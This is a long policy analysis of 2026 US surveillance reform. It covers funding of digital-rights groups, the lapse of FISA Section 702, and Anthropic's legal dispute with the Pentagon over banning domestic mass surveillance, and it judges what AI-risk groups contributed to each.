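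Advocates often compare their budgets with the spending they oppose. In a fundraising appeal, EPIC says that the Department of Homeland Security and its immigration enforcement agency, ICE, are spending billions of dollars on Palantir and other contractors. EPIC gives no total or time period, and contracts can run for years and include ordinary office software. But even $1 billion would be about 28 times the high estimate of the three groups' spending on surveillance work and nearly 100 times the low one.

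That imbalance is a poor measure of neglectedness, because the formula counts resources that go toward solving a problem, and surveillance contracts enlarge it. Such spending belongs under scale, because a bigger system can watch more people. It may also make the problem less solvable, since contractors who earn more from surveillance have more reason to defend it in Congress.

Advocates do not have to match the government's spending. *Carpenter*, one defendant's case, changed the rules for every police department in the country. A ban on buying location data would apply equally to a $1 million contract and a $100 million one, though agencies might switch to other data.

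A frontier-risk group would learn more by comparing surveillance reform with its usual work. A group that considered frontier AI policy ten times as important as surveillance reform, and equally solvable, would favor surveillance reform only if AI policy already received more than ten times as much money. Using the guesses above, that threshold is between $100 million and $350 million a year. The answer therefore depends on how important the group considers each danger, and more accurate spending figures from the ACLU would not settle it.

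A narrower field, such as what AI models can infer from purchased data, would look much more neglected, but its scale would also be smaller.

### How effective altruists have judged the area

Well before the campaigns of 2026, the researcher Ben Garfinkel (2018) told effective altruists in a conference talk that they seldom thought about surveillance. He said they should perhaps think about it a lot more, especially if they cared about the long-run future.

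Garfinkel described two bad futures. In one, governments combine ever more data with automated analysis, and political institutions become more authoritarian. In the other, surveillance is too weak to stop a small group with a cheap means of mass killing, such as an engineered pathogen. People usually discuss these dangers as a trade-off between privacy and security. Garfinkel thought that technology could reduce the trade-off, and that too few people were working on how to do this.

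His simplest illustration is a bag that may contain a bomb. A police officer who opens it sees everything the owner is carrying, while an officer with a well-trained sniffer dog learns only whether there is a bomb. Cryptography can do something similar with data. Suppose the same unknown person robs three banks. Police might collect the phone records of the tens of thousands of people who were near the banks and look for a number that appears on all three lists. With secure multiparty computation, they can find the matching number without seeing the others. Another technique, the zero-knowledge proof, can let an agency show it is following an approved procedure without publishing the details.

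Garfinkel thinks automated surveillance might also be easier to supervise than human officers, because auditors can inspect a program's code, measure its error rate and keep reliable logs of what it did. That argument is weaker for today's large AI models, because no one can tell how they will behave by reading their code, but auditors can still keep logs and measure error rates.

Garfinkel identified a need for research on designing surveillance that is accountable and reveals less about people. He did not argue that campaigns against surveillance were short of people, and he called his own view "fairly non-expert". His talk is therefore better evidence for funding technical research than for joining another coalition letter. Designing less intrusive surveillance can also conflict with campaigning against surveillance. A cryptographic search of three sets of phone records is less intrusive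 than collecting them all, but civil-liberties lawyers may object that police still searched thousands of people without suspicion.

80,000 Hours later rated surveillance a "potential highest priority area", according to the EA Forum's reference entry *Surveillance*, which users last edited in July 2022. The rating meant that closer study might place surveillance among the top global problems. It was not a finding that more money was needed.

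The entry suggests that the movement did not take the investigation far. It lists ten forum posts from 2018 to 2024, some only loosely about surveillance. One is about whether preventing catastrophe requires some minimally invasive form of mass surveillance. The recommended readings also concern less invasive surveillance, with titles about privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance and safe crime detection. Ten posts in six years is very little attention for a possible top priority, but the count measures only one movement's interest. Over the same years, the ACLU and EFF had their own staff bringing surveillance cases.

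80,000 Hours has since turned to extreme power concentration, the danger that a few people use advanced AI to gain lasting control. They could do this through surveillance, among other means such as automated military force. Even if few people work on power concentration, it would not follow that warrant rules are neglected, because specialist lawyers have worked on them for decades. The question of how a would-be autocrat could use AI to monitor officials and soldiers might be neglected, since digital-rights groups have less reason to study it.

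### Grants to digital-rights groups

General-purpose foundations funded surveillance policy work long before frontier-risk groups took an interest in it. Ford Foundation's *American Civil Liberties Union Foundation (ACLUF)* records a $600,000 grant to the Speech, Privacy, and Technology Project for June 2013 to May 2015. That is $300,000 a year, enough for perhaps one or two experienced lawyers and their overheads. The MacArthur Foundation has also supported the project's lawsuits, policy advocacy and work with internet standards bodies. It separately paid for a strategy meeting where ACLU staff from around the country and outside experts discussed how AI affected racial justice, immigrants' rights, free speech and privacy. The ACLU therefore doesn't need a frontier-risk funder to introduce it to AI.

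Some catastrophic-risk money has also gone to digital-rights groups. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving, gave EFF about $200,000 to work on the social effects of AI. That was roughly 1 percent of EFF's revenue for the fiscal year, which Siviq's *Electronic Frontier Foundation Inc* lists as $17.4 million. In 2017 EFF published a tracker of AI progress on standard tests, which helped people see how fast AI was advancing but did little directly for surveillance reform. A grant to a digital-rights group can build expertise in frontier AI risk just as easily as in digital rights.

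In 2024 the Future of Life Institute offered up to $4 million for projects against AI-driven power concentration, more than EPIC spent on all its programs in 2023. The call covered power concentration in general, so only the money that went to surveillance projects added to this field's funding. If the whole sum had gone to surveillance policy, it would have increased the three groups' estimated spending by 11 to 39 percent.

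Frontier-risk funders do not appear among EFF's most prominent foundation supporters. In its 2025 report, EFF thanks the Ford Foundation, the Filecoin Foundation for the Decentralized Web, the Kaphan Foundation, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and four companies, including the search engine DuckDuckGo. Funders interested in the open internet and public-interest technology seem to have provided more of the support than those interested in AI catastrophe.

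### Whether the groups are short of money

The ACLU is well funded overall. Its grants and contributions rose 64 percent in the year to March 2025, which included Donald Trump's return to the presidency. It ended the year with $974.6 million in net assets and planned to hire 105 more people. Public alarm evidently brings in large sums, but donors alarmed about deportations may not want their money spent on Section 702.

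EFF's revenue, by contrast, fell 26 percent in the year to June 2025, from $29.4 million to $21.6 million. Its spending rose 18 percent, and it ran a deficit of $4.2 million. Most of the fall in revenue came from "other revenue," which dropped to $0.7 million from an unusually high $6 million the year before. Contributions and grants fell 12 percent.

EFF's income has also swung this much before. Siviq lists revenue of $17.1 million in 2015, $11.1 million in 2016 and $17.4 million in 2017. Over the longer run, EFF's spending grew from $3.9 million in 2011 to $25.8 million in 2025. Its net assets of $56.1 million would cover more than two years of spending at the current rate, although they include its building and an endowment. A group in this position can survive a bad year, but it cannot run deficits indefinitely and may hesitate to hire.

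EPIC has made the clearest public request for money. It asked supporters for $1 million by June 2026 to fund a campaign called Stop the Surveillance State. That amount is about 41 percent of EPIC's program spending in 2023 and would pay for about five people for a year at EFF's average cost per employee. EPIC says it accepts no government funding or corporate sponsorship, so it depends more on foundations and individual donors.

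According to the appeal, EPIC is building a database of the contractors and data systems behind ICE's surveillance, and developing new legal theories for suing the companies that profit from such systems. It also wants to push for limits on face recognition and on government purchases of data. A broad coalition already supports limits on those purchases. The database and legal theories look less likely to duplicate other groups' work, though EFF also investigates government surveillance technology.

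A fundraising appeal is weak evidence of need, because every nonprofit can describe something it would do with more money. The whole field may not be struggling, either. The Fight for the Future Education Fund, another small group and the educational arm of an online campaigning organization, increased its net assets from $1.5 million to $2.1 million in the year to June 2025, and its cash rose from $1.2 million to $2 million. These sums are small, and one year's surplus may be a reserve against a bad year, but they do not suggest that donations have collapsed across the sector.

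### Whether a new grant would add to other money

A grant for surveillance work can increase spending on that work by less than the amount of the grant. Suppose the ACLU pays its surveillance lawyers from general funds, and a donor gives $500,000 that the ACLU may spend only on them. If managers then move $300,000 of general funds to immigration cases, spending on surveillance work grows by $200,000, and the other $300,000 in effect pays for immigration cases. If the donor considers those cases half as valuable as surveillance work, the gift is worth as much to them as a $350,000 increase in surveillance spending.

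This kind of shift is easiest in a large organization with plenty of unrestricted money and urgent demands elsewhere. It is harder at EPIC, where surveillance is central to the mission and $500,000 would be about a fifth of a year's program spending. It is also harder when the grant pays for something the organization had no plans to do. EFF could probably afford one AI researcher out of its reserves. If it has not hired one to test what models infer from location data, a grant for that post probably pays for work that would not otherwise be done, at least until EFF would have created the post itself.

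A gift may also change how much other donors give. If EPIC was going to reach $1 million anyway and its supporters stop giving once it does, an early gift from a frontier-risk funder partly replaces theirs. But a gift can also attract more money. EPIC asks anyone who pledges $50,000 or more to challenge others to join, and a public pledge from a respected funder may persuade foundations that know little about AI to give. The groups' accounts don't show which effect is larger.

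The effect of a donation also depends on where the money would otherwise have gone. Money diverted from AI safety increases funding for surveillance policy but reduces it for AI safety. Moving a donation from EFF to a frontier-risk group's privacy project adds no funding to surveillance policy, and may shift work from experienced staff to beginners.

Before making a restricted grant, a funder could ask for the surveillance team's budget for the previous three years and its planned budget without the grant. If the recipient promised to maintain its own contribution and hire another person, the funder could check a year later whether the team had grown. The funder would learn far more from this than from the organization's total revenue, and the burden would be modest for a $200,000 grant.

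## The 2026 fight over renewing Section 702

Every law renewing Section 702 since 2008 has set a new expiry date, and Congress has usually changed the program when one of those dates came up. The 2024 renewal set the next expiry date as April 20, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*. Digital-rights groups were preparing for that date by December 2025, when they sent the House Judiciary Committee their list of reforms.

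### How the program collects and searches messages

Under the older parts of FISA, officials who want to monitor someone must generally show a judge probable cause that the person is an agent of a foreign power. Section 702 instead lets a court approve a whole program. Once a year, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence send the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court their rules for choosing targets, handling Americans' information and searching the results. The judges check whether those rules comply with the law, but they do not approve each target (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal*, 2026). Agencies then pick foreigners they reasonably believe are abroad and order US phone, email and cloud companies to hand over the targets' communications.

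*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) quotes an official estimate that the government had 349,823 targets in 2025. Agencies call the capture of Americans' messages to and from these targets incidental collection. The argument over warrants concerns later searches of the collected messages for a particular American. In 2019, a federal appeals court held that such a search is a separate event under the Fourth Amendment from the original collection. In 2025, a district court ruled in *United States v. Hasbajrami* that the search needs a warrant.

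The FBI reported 119,383 searches for Americans' data in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. Supporters of the program can argue that tighter internal rules, which Congress wrote into law in 2024, have ended the worst excesses. Reformers can reply that judges could handle about 20 searches a day, and that the total rose by a third in 2025 with those rules in force.

Supporters of renewal usually cite the program's overall value. House Intelligence Committee Democrats' *One-Page Fact Sheet* (2026) credits Section 702 with contributing to 63 percent of the articles in the President's Daily Brief, the president's intelligence summary. But most of that value presumably comes from watching foreigners, which the reform would still allow without individual warrants. In 2023, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the program's main government watchdog, assessed searches for Americans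 separately. As Americans for Responsible Innovation notes, the board found that agencies had not shown these searches to have "nearly as significant value as the Section 702 program overall".

### What the reform bill would change

On March 12, 2026, Senators Ron Wyden (D) and Mike Lee (R) and Representatives Zoe Lofgren (D) and Warren Davidson (R) introduced the Government Surveillance Reform Act, an updated version of an earlier bill. The bill would renew Section 702 for four years, add a warrant requirement and close the data broker loophole.

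The other provisions, listed in *Lofgren, Davidson, Wyden, and Lee Introduce Bipartisan FISA Reform Bill* (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, 2026), would mostly stop agencies from getting around those two rules. Agencies could not target a foreigner as a pretext for reading an American's messages. They could not run the same kinds of searches on data they collected outside FISA. The bill would also repeal a 2024 provision that expanded which businesses and people the government can force to help with surveillance.

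One provision would require federal law enforcement to get a warrant for location information, web browsing data, car data, and records of what people type into search engines and chatbots. Asking a chatbot about an illness or a protest can reveal as much as a private letter, so this protection could matter more as chatbot use grows.

### The campaign before the newcomers

In April 2024, a House amendment to add a warrant requirement to that year's renewal of Section 702 failed on a 212 to 212 tie. One more vote in favor would have put the requirement in the House bill, though the Senate would still have had to accept it. The Alliance for Secure AI, one of the three frontier-risk groups that signed the March 2026 letter, did not yet exist at the time.

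The campaign also had supporters on the right. Fourteen organizations endorsed the reform bill when it appeared, none of them a frontier-risk group. They included the ACLU, EPIC and the Center for Democracy and Technology, as well as Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, and the Project for Privacy and Surveillance Accountability. Bob Goodlatte, the Project's senior policy adviser, is a Republican who once chaired the House Judiciary Committee. Demand Progress (2026) said at the time that it had been leading a bipartisan coalition for reform.

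The campaign also didn't need anyone to point out the connection with AI. When Wyden introduced the bill, he said that AI and the growing market in personal data had far outpaced the laws that protect privacy. Alex Marthews of Restore the Fourth, a civil-liberties group, said the bill would restrain "AI-driven misuse" of classified databases. Both statements came about a week before the coalition letter with AI in its headline.

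### The letter of March 19

Demand Progress and the Project On Government Oversight sent the letter after House Speaker Mike Johnson announced plans for a quick renewal vote. The coalition argued that the law had not kept up with AI, which makes invasive surveillance possible on an unprecedented scale. Demand Progress linked this concern to the Pentagon's demand that its AI contractors allow analysis of bulk commercial data on Americans.

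This was a clear argument for closing the data broker loophole, the only reform the letter made a condition of renewal. Wyden had made a similar argument the week before. Eleven of the bill's 14 endorsers signed the letter, so most of the campaign's core supported both.

Demand Progress did seem to value one of the new signers, the Future of Life Institute. It was the only AI organization among the eight signers, out of 133, that Demand Progress highlighted in its announcement. The support of a well-known group that worries about AI catastrophe may have made the letter's AI argument more credible to journalists or congressional staff. But Demand Progress could have claimed support from AI organizations without any frontier-risk group, because the AI Now Institute and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which study AI's effects on society, also signed.

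Demand Progress also publicized a poll on renewal:

| Voters' view | Share |
|---|---:|
| Renew without reforms | 12% |
| Renew only with significant reforms | 37% |
| Do not renew | 37% |

The remaining 14 percent presumably gave another answer or had no opinion. In this poll, 74 percent of voters opposed renewal without changes, split evenly between reforming the program and ending it. Demand Progress's announcement did not include the pollster, sample size or dates. The poll described reform mainly as a ban on buying data without a court order, so it is weak evidence of support for a warrant requirement. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* (2026) remarks that most Americans do not discuss surveillance law at the dinner table, and answers about unfamiliar subjects can depend heavily on the wording. Still, the campaign already had its own polling, which newcomers with money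 might otherwise have supplied.

The letter seems to have changed few minds among the Democrats reformers most needed. In the next big vote, on April 29, about six weeks after the letter, 42 House Democrats supported a three-year renewal with only minor changes. *Hakeem Jeffries Finally Finds a Spine* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Democratic leaders let members vote as they wished. The letter may have kept other members from supporting renewal, but it did not persuade the party's leaders to organize against renewal.

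### ARI's letters and analysis

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which counts as a frontier-risk group only on a loose definition, did not sign the March letter. It joined civil-rights, privacy and consumer groups in separate letters to House and Senate committee leaders, asking for a warrant requirement and an end to the data broker loophole. Rocco's undated press release, *Civil Society Groups Urge Congress to Close Surveillance Loopholes Supercharged by AI*, gives the number of groups as 14 but names 15, perhaps because ARI did not count itself.

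The two demands were already in the reform bill. The letters' argument about AI was somewhat more detailed than the one in March. The coalition wrote that AI would make privacy violations easier to scale and harder to detect. Garfinkel had suggested almost the opposite in 2018, arguing that automated surveillance might be easier to supervise than human officers because auditors can inspect its logs. Which is right depends on how agencies design their systems. Abuse may be easier to find than it was with human analysts if each query to a model leaves a record that an outside auditor can read, but it may be much harder to find if the model draws on dozens of databases and keeps no record of why it flagged someone. A short technical paper on what agencies should have to log would have given the committees requirements they could write into law.

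In ARI's longer policy analysis of August 20, 2026, Allie Maloney supports the reform bill and answers the complaint that warrants would slow investigations. She also includes an interactive walkthrough in which the reader plays an investigator who lacks a warrant for a man named Bob Smith and searches for him in the Section 702 database instead. The walkthrough makes a confusing legal problem easy to understand and could be useful to a new congressional aide.

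Most of the legal substance, however, comes from others. Maloney relies on the *Hasbajrami* rulings, the oversight board's 2023 report and research by the Congressional Research Service, and she acknowledges that advocates had been issuing warnings for years. ARI adds a clear explanation for readers who follow AI policy but may not follow surveillance law. That has some value if those readers include lawmakers' technology staff, whom privacy lawyers may reach less often.

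There is little sign that lawmakers used any of this. The reform bill was introduced five months before the analysis came out, so the analysis could not have shaped its original text. Lawmakers also did not mention AI among their reasons when the fight peaked in June. The six quoted in Roll Call's *Surveillance reauthorization stuck amid Trump’s Pulte pick* (2026) talked about the choice of intelligence director, national security, the timing of an extension and a warrant requirement. Private briefings might have had effects that the press did not report, but nobody has described any.

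### Why the law lapsed

Congress missed the April deadline and extended it to June 12. Shortly before that date, the leaders of the renewal effort appeared to have succeeded when Republican Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley and Democratic Senator Mark Warner announced a long-term deal. President Trump then chose Bill Pulte, head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats objected that Pulte had no intelligence experience and had referred some of Trump's perceived enemies for prosecution over their mortgages.

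On June 11 the House rejected a short-term extension by 218 votes to 198. Dozens of the 42 Democrats who had supported the long-term renewal in April now voted no, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, cited Pulte when he urged them to do so. If 24 of those who switched had voted yes, the extension would have had a majority of 222 to 194. A short extension is usually easier to support than a three-year one, so the reversal is hard to explain without Pulte. Two days before the vote, Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, said that enough Democrats would support Section 702 if Trump addressed their concerns about Pulte.

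Digital-rights groups had kept up the pressure on these members, and dozens of civil-society organizations wrote to the 42 Democrats, urging them not to switch back if Trump dropped Pulte. Some members may have found it easier to vote no because their allies had spent months criticizing the program. But Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, who had switched because of Pulte, wanted a quick renewal again by November. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) describes the collapse in Democratic support as real but not permanent.

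Pulte's appointment only partly explains the expiry, because Democrats would have had no vote to withhold in June if Congress had passed a three-year extension in April. EFF's Guariglia attributes the expiry to a lack of consensus on the terms of renewal, and some Republicans also resisted. Seven Senate Republicans voted to block debate on the bipartisan deal, according to *FISA spy tool to lapse June 12 unless deal can get done* (Bullis, 2026). In the House, Republican Thomas Massie said a group of members would fight for a warrant requirement.

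The lapse therefore probably required both the long dispute over reform and the sudden dispute over Pulte. The established campaign deserves some credit for the reform dispute. Frontier-risk groups joined that dispute years after it began, and their share of the credit is probably very small.

Pulte's appointment also explains the June vote better than it explains the continued lapse. Trump announced a different nominee, the federal prosecutor Jay Clayton, hours after the House vote, but Congress still had not renewed the law by November. One obstacle was that Trump had linked any extension to election legislation, as *FISA Section 702 Lapses as Congress and White House Clash Over Extension* reports. Another was that the lapse changed very little in practice.

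Collection continued after June 12 because the surveillance court had approved another year of the program on March 17, and the law keeps existing orders in force until they expire. Agencies can therefore keep collecting messages, and searching them for Americans, until March 17, 2027. The Brennan Center made this point in a one-page briefing that warned lawmakers against being frightened into a renewal. In *Pulte or Not, the Surveillance State Won't Stop* (Baratta, 2026), the Brennan Center lawyer Hannah James calls the danger of an imminent lapse "effectively a myth".

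This legal point was arguably the most useful expertise in the fight. Members of Congress who believed that surveillance would stop at midnight had a strong reason to accept a bad bill, and knowing that it would continue for nine months made it easier to vote no. The surveillance court had set a precedent in 2008, when it ruled that orders issued under an earlier law remained valid after that law expired. The knowledge came from specialists in surveillance law. When ARI told its readers in August that the absence of a deadline gave Congress time for reform, it was passing on an argument that the Brennan Center and EPIC had already made.

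If Congress does nothing by March 2027, agencies will generally need a court order for each target again. They could get orders for only a small fraction of the almost 350,000 targets. In June, Cotton and Grassley asked the administration to look for other ways to collect the same intelligence and, if necessary, to draft an executive order. Letting the law expire therefore might not reduce surveillance, which is one reason the reform bill also covers data collected outside FISA.

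### The attempt to use the defense bill

The November midterm elections gave supporters of the program a new reason to hurry, because Democrats won control of both chambers from January 2027. Himes, who is in line to chair the Intelligence Committee, told The Hill that a renewal early next year would produce "a very different 702". Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reports that Republican Senator Mike Rounds described a plan to attach renewal to the annual defense bill before the new Congress arrives. The director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the CIA director also wrote to Congress asking it to restore the law.

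The defense bill was by then in a conference committee, where negotiators from the two chambers settle on a single text. Members normally vote on that text as a whole and cannot amend it. If renewal were added then, reformers would lose the chance to repeat the 2024 vote on a warrant requirement, and any member who objected to the surveillance would have to vote against the entire defense bill. In their letter of November 12, Demand Progress, EFF and their allies called adding renewal at this stage "a serious procedural and substantive failure" and again asked for both main reforms.

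The negotiators had not settled the matter by November 18, and the December 4 summary of the dispute still described it as open. A long renewal without reforms would probably delay the next good opportunity for years. If the attempt to pass one fails, reformers will negotiate with a friendlier Congress, and the March expiry will pressure the program's supporters. Wyden told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform.

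Frontier-risk groups have one relevant advantage in this fight, since Encode has already secured a provision in a defense bill and should know how such negotiations work. But the same negotiators are dealing with provisions on military AI, and a small group that asks them for help with Section 702 may have less influence over the provisions it knows best.

### What the newcomers supplied

Frontier-risk groups might have contributed most on the question of what AI systems may do with data that an agency lawfully holds. The reform bill's summary lists no provision specifically about this, and most of the provisions it does list limit which data officials can obtain and read. Suppose an agency told a language model to read the entire Section 702 database and list anyone who seemed suspicious. No official would have searched for an American by name, but the model would have read many Americans'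 messages. According to the Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren's *The Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (2026), the bill requires a warrant to "access" Americans' data. A court might or might not decide that this applies when only software does the reading.

Lawyers who know FISA could draft a rule to cover such a case, but they would benefit from the help of people who understand how these models store, summarize and pass on what they read. Neither the March letter nor ARI's letters appear to include a request for such a rule. The letters cited AI as a new reason for older reforms. This was a sensible way to build a coalition, because 133 organizations can agree on a familiar demand more easily than on a technical one, but it made little use of the newcomers' most distinctive knowledge.

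There is no sign of new money either. Demand Progress says grassroots contributions make its activism and policy work possible, and neither coalition named a frontier-risk funder in its announcement. The Future of Life Institute could have paid for advertising in the districts of the 42 Democrats, or for an independent poll with published methods. If it did either, it has not publicized it.

There is slightly better evidence that ARI added supporters. Five of the 15 organizations named in its announcement are not listed as signers of the March letter: ARI itself, the National Action Network, the National Hispanic Media Coalition, TechEquity Action and The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. If ARI recruited the other four, it widened the campaign among civil-rights groups. But the March coalition already included many similar organizations, and Demand Progress or EPIC, which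 both signed ARI's letters, could have invited the same four groups. ARI may only have given them a convenient occasion to sign.

Republican votes were scarcer. The Alliance for Secure AI could plausibly have helped, given its founder's background in the Tea Party and Republican campaigns. A private meeting between him and an undecided Republican would have helped far more than another signature. But Americans for Prosperity and Goodlatte's group were already working with the campaign, and Republicans such as Lee, Davidson and Massie had their own reasons to support a warrant requirement. The Alliance's only public contribution to the March letter was its signature.

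All this took the frontier-risk groups very little work. Even ARI's analysis may have taken one person only a week or two, and a slight chance of influencing a vote as close as the one in 2024 could justify that. It would be harder to justify hiring a full-time lobbyist to repeat demands that the ACLU, EPIC and Demand Progress already make to the same offices. The same salary could pay for someone to work out, with those groups' lawyers, how a warrant requirement should apply to AI systems that search without being given a name.

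## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over domestic surveillance

In the weeks before the March letter on Section 702, a contract dispute raised the related question of whether a company that sells AI to the military can forbid its use for watching Americans. Anthropic tried to forbid this use, and the Pentagon declared the company a security risk. Digital-rights groups, retired officers, theologians and employees of rival AI companies filed briefs in the resulting lawsuits, but apparently no frontier-risk group did.

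### How a contract dispute became a blacklist

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described what followed in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial ones and permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. But they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts and had no technical way to enforce its terms.

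For about two years the Pentagon accepted this. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall it asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered staff to put a similar clause in every contract for AI services.

Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei told the Pentagon that existing law was not written for what AI can now do with information about Americans. He also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

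On February 24, Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If he didn't, the Pentagon would either label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from government work or invoke the Defense Production Act, which can compel a company to supply the military. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

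The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even on work unrelated to defense. The formal designation followed on March 3. The next morning Emil Michael, the official who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote to him that they were "very close" to a deal.

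In his memo justifying the designation, Michael argued that the Pentagon could not depend on a supplier that might interfere with its software during a war. He also wrote that Anthropic had demanded an approval role in military operations. He later explained that Anthropic had said at a December meeting that officials would have to call the company when they needed an exception to its limits. A commander might reasonably object to phoning a contractor in the middle of an operation. That objection is a reason to choose another supplier, which Amodei had offered to help with, but it does little to justify barring Anthropic from unrelated civilian agencies.

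### Two lawsuits with opposite results

Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that the Pentagon had made separate designations under two laws, so the company went to two courts on March 9.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Early ruling | March 26: blocked the government's actions | April 8: left the exclusion in force |
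| Decision | August 27: for Anthropic on most claims | September 25: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Latest step | Trial court closed the case | Anthropic sought a rehearing on October 13 |

The California case also covered Trump's order and Hegseth's boycott. Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and that it had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk. By then the government had dropped its argument that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, and argued instead that the company might deliver a future version with hidden flaws. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

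The D.C. judges gave more weight to the Pentagon's judgment. In its *Order* (2026) of April 8, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit weighed a limited financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in September that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, apparently because she thought Anthropic fell outside the law's definition.

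As a result, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain, although Lin ruled against the wider penalties. Anthropic told the full D.C. Circuit that the decision puts US companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by November 20 whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to grant a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

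Neither court decided whether the Pentagon may use AI for mass surveillance of Americans. Even if Anthropic won completely, the Pentagon could still buy AI from a company with weaker terms.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a leaked message to his staff, Amodei called the deal's safeguards "safety theater". Anthropic competes with OpenAI and had just lost the Pentagon as a customer, so the deal's terms are better evidence about the safeguards than his opinion is.

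OpenAI said its agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance while permitting lawful uses. After critics objected that the law permits a great deal, the company announced additional wording in early March, under which the Pentagon would not intentionally use OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance of Americans, including by tracking them through purchased data. The restriction on purchased data would be stricter than current law.

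What the clause prohibits depends largely on the word "intentionally". If an AI system read Americans' messages while looking for foreign spies, officials could call that incidental, as they do with collection under Section 702. They could also argue that looking up one named suspect in a database they lawfully hold is an investigation, not surveillance. A stronger clause would specify which searches of Americans' data need a warrant and let someone outside the Pentagon inspect the logs.

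Anthropic's terms had similar weaknesses. A ban on "mass" surveillance leaves room to argue about how many people must be monitored before it applies, and Anthropic could not check whether the Pentagon complied. The two contracts may therefore differ less in practice than the public dispute suggested. Anthropic did show, however, that it would give up the contract to avoid removing the ban.

### What each brief contributed

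By the main round of argument in the D.C. Circuit, fifteen amicus briefs supported Anthropic and one supported the Pentagon. With so many on one side, most probably repeated points the judges would have read anyway. Four of the briefs are especially useful for comparing what digital-rights groups and people with technical knowledge can offer.

The ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) filed the brief most directly about surveillance. ACLU and CDT (2026) cited their long record in surveillance cases, including *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA*. In that challenge to Section 702, the Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that the plaintiffs could not sue because they could not show that the government was monitoring them. The 2026 brief explained how AI applied to huge datasets can expose private lives, discourage free speech and lead to discriminatory profiling, and why existing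 privacy law, with its data broker loophole, does not prevent this. The ACLU used the announcement of the brief to promote a bill against government data purchases. The two organizations had thus covered the general argument about AI surveillance by March 16, a week after Anthropic sued.

EFF joined the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, and the libertarian Cato Institute in a First Amendment brief. According to Lima-Strong and Hendrix (2026), in *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic’s Fight with the Pentagon*, the groups argued that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for disagreeing with it. They also argued that Anthropic's choices about what Claude produces are expressive, so forcing the company to change them would be compelled speech. Cato's presence may have helped show that concern about the case extended beyond the left.

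The compelled-speech argument creates a problem for frontier-risk groups, because if a model's outputs count as its developer's speech, companies could use the same principle to resist safety laws that restrict what models may produce. Lin did not need to decide whether outputs are the developer's speech, because her ruling relied on retaliation against Anthropic for what its leaders had said in public.

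Nearly 50 OpenAI and Google employees filed in their personal capacities, according to Lima-Strong and Hendrix, though Lin's ruling mentions 38. They argued that the best current AI systems cannot reliably choose targets without human control, and that no one should make such systems available for domestic mass surveillance. They also warned that punishing Anthropic would discourage people in the industry from openly discussing AI's risks.

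Lin cited this warning as evidence that the government's actions would deter others from speaking. The evidence was unusual because the employees were describing their own profession and worked for Anthropic's competitors. But Lin would very probably have reached the same conclusion without the brief, because the government did not dispute that part of Anthropic's case and trade associations had also told her that their members feared similar treatment.

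Access Now, an international digital-rights group, and three other organizations filed a brief supporting neither side. They argued that the Pentagon's use of Claude in war was illegal because it left people too little time to judge whether targets were lawful, and they accused Anthropic and the Pentagon of committing war crimes together. Their brief was a useful correction to the view of Anthropic as a defender of human rights, because the company's surveillance limit protected only Americans and its terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence.

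### The brief that frontier-risk groups did not file

Lima-Strong and Hendrix's March 23 survey includes no brief from a frontier-risk group, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists none in the D.C. case from a group that clearly fits that description. Neither source covers briefs filed in California after March 23, so a frontier-risk group may have filed one there later.

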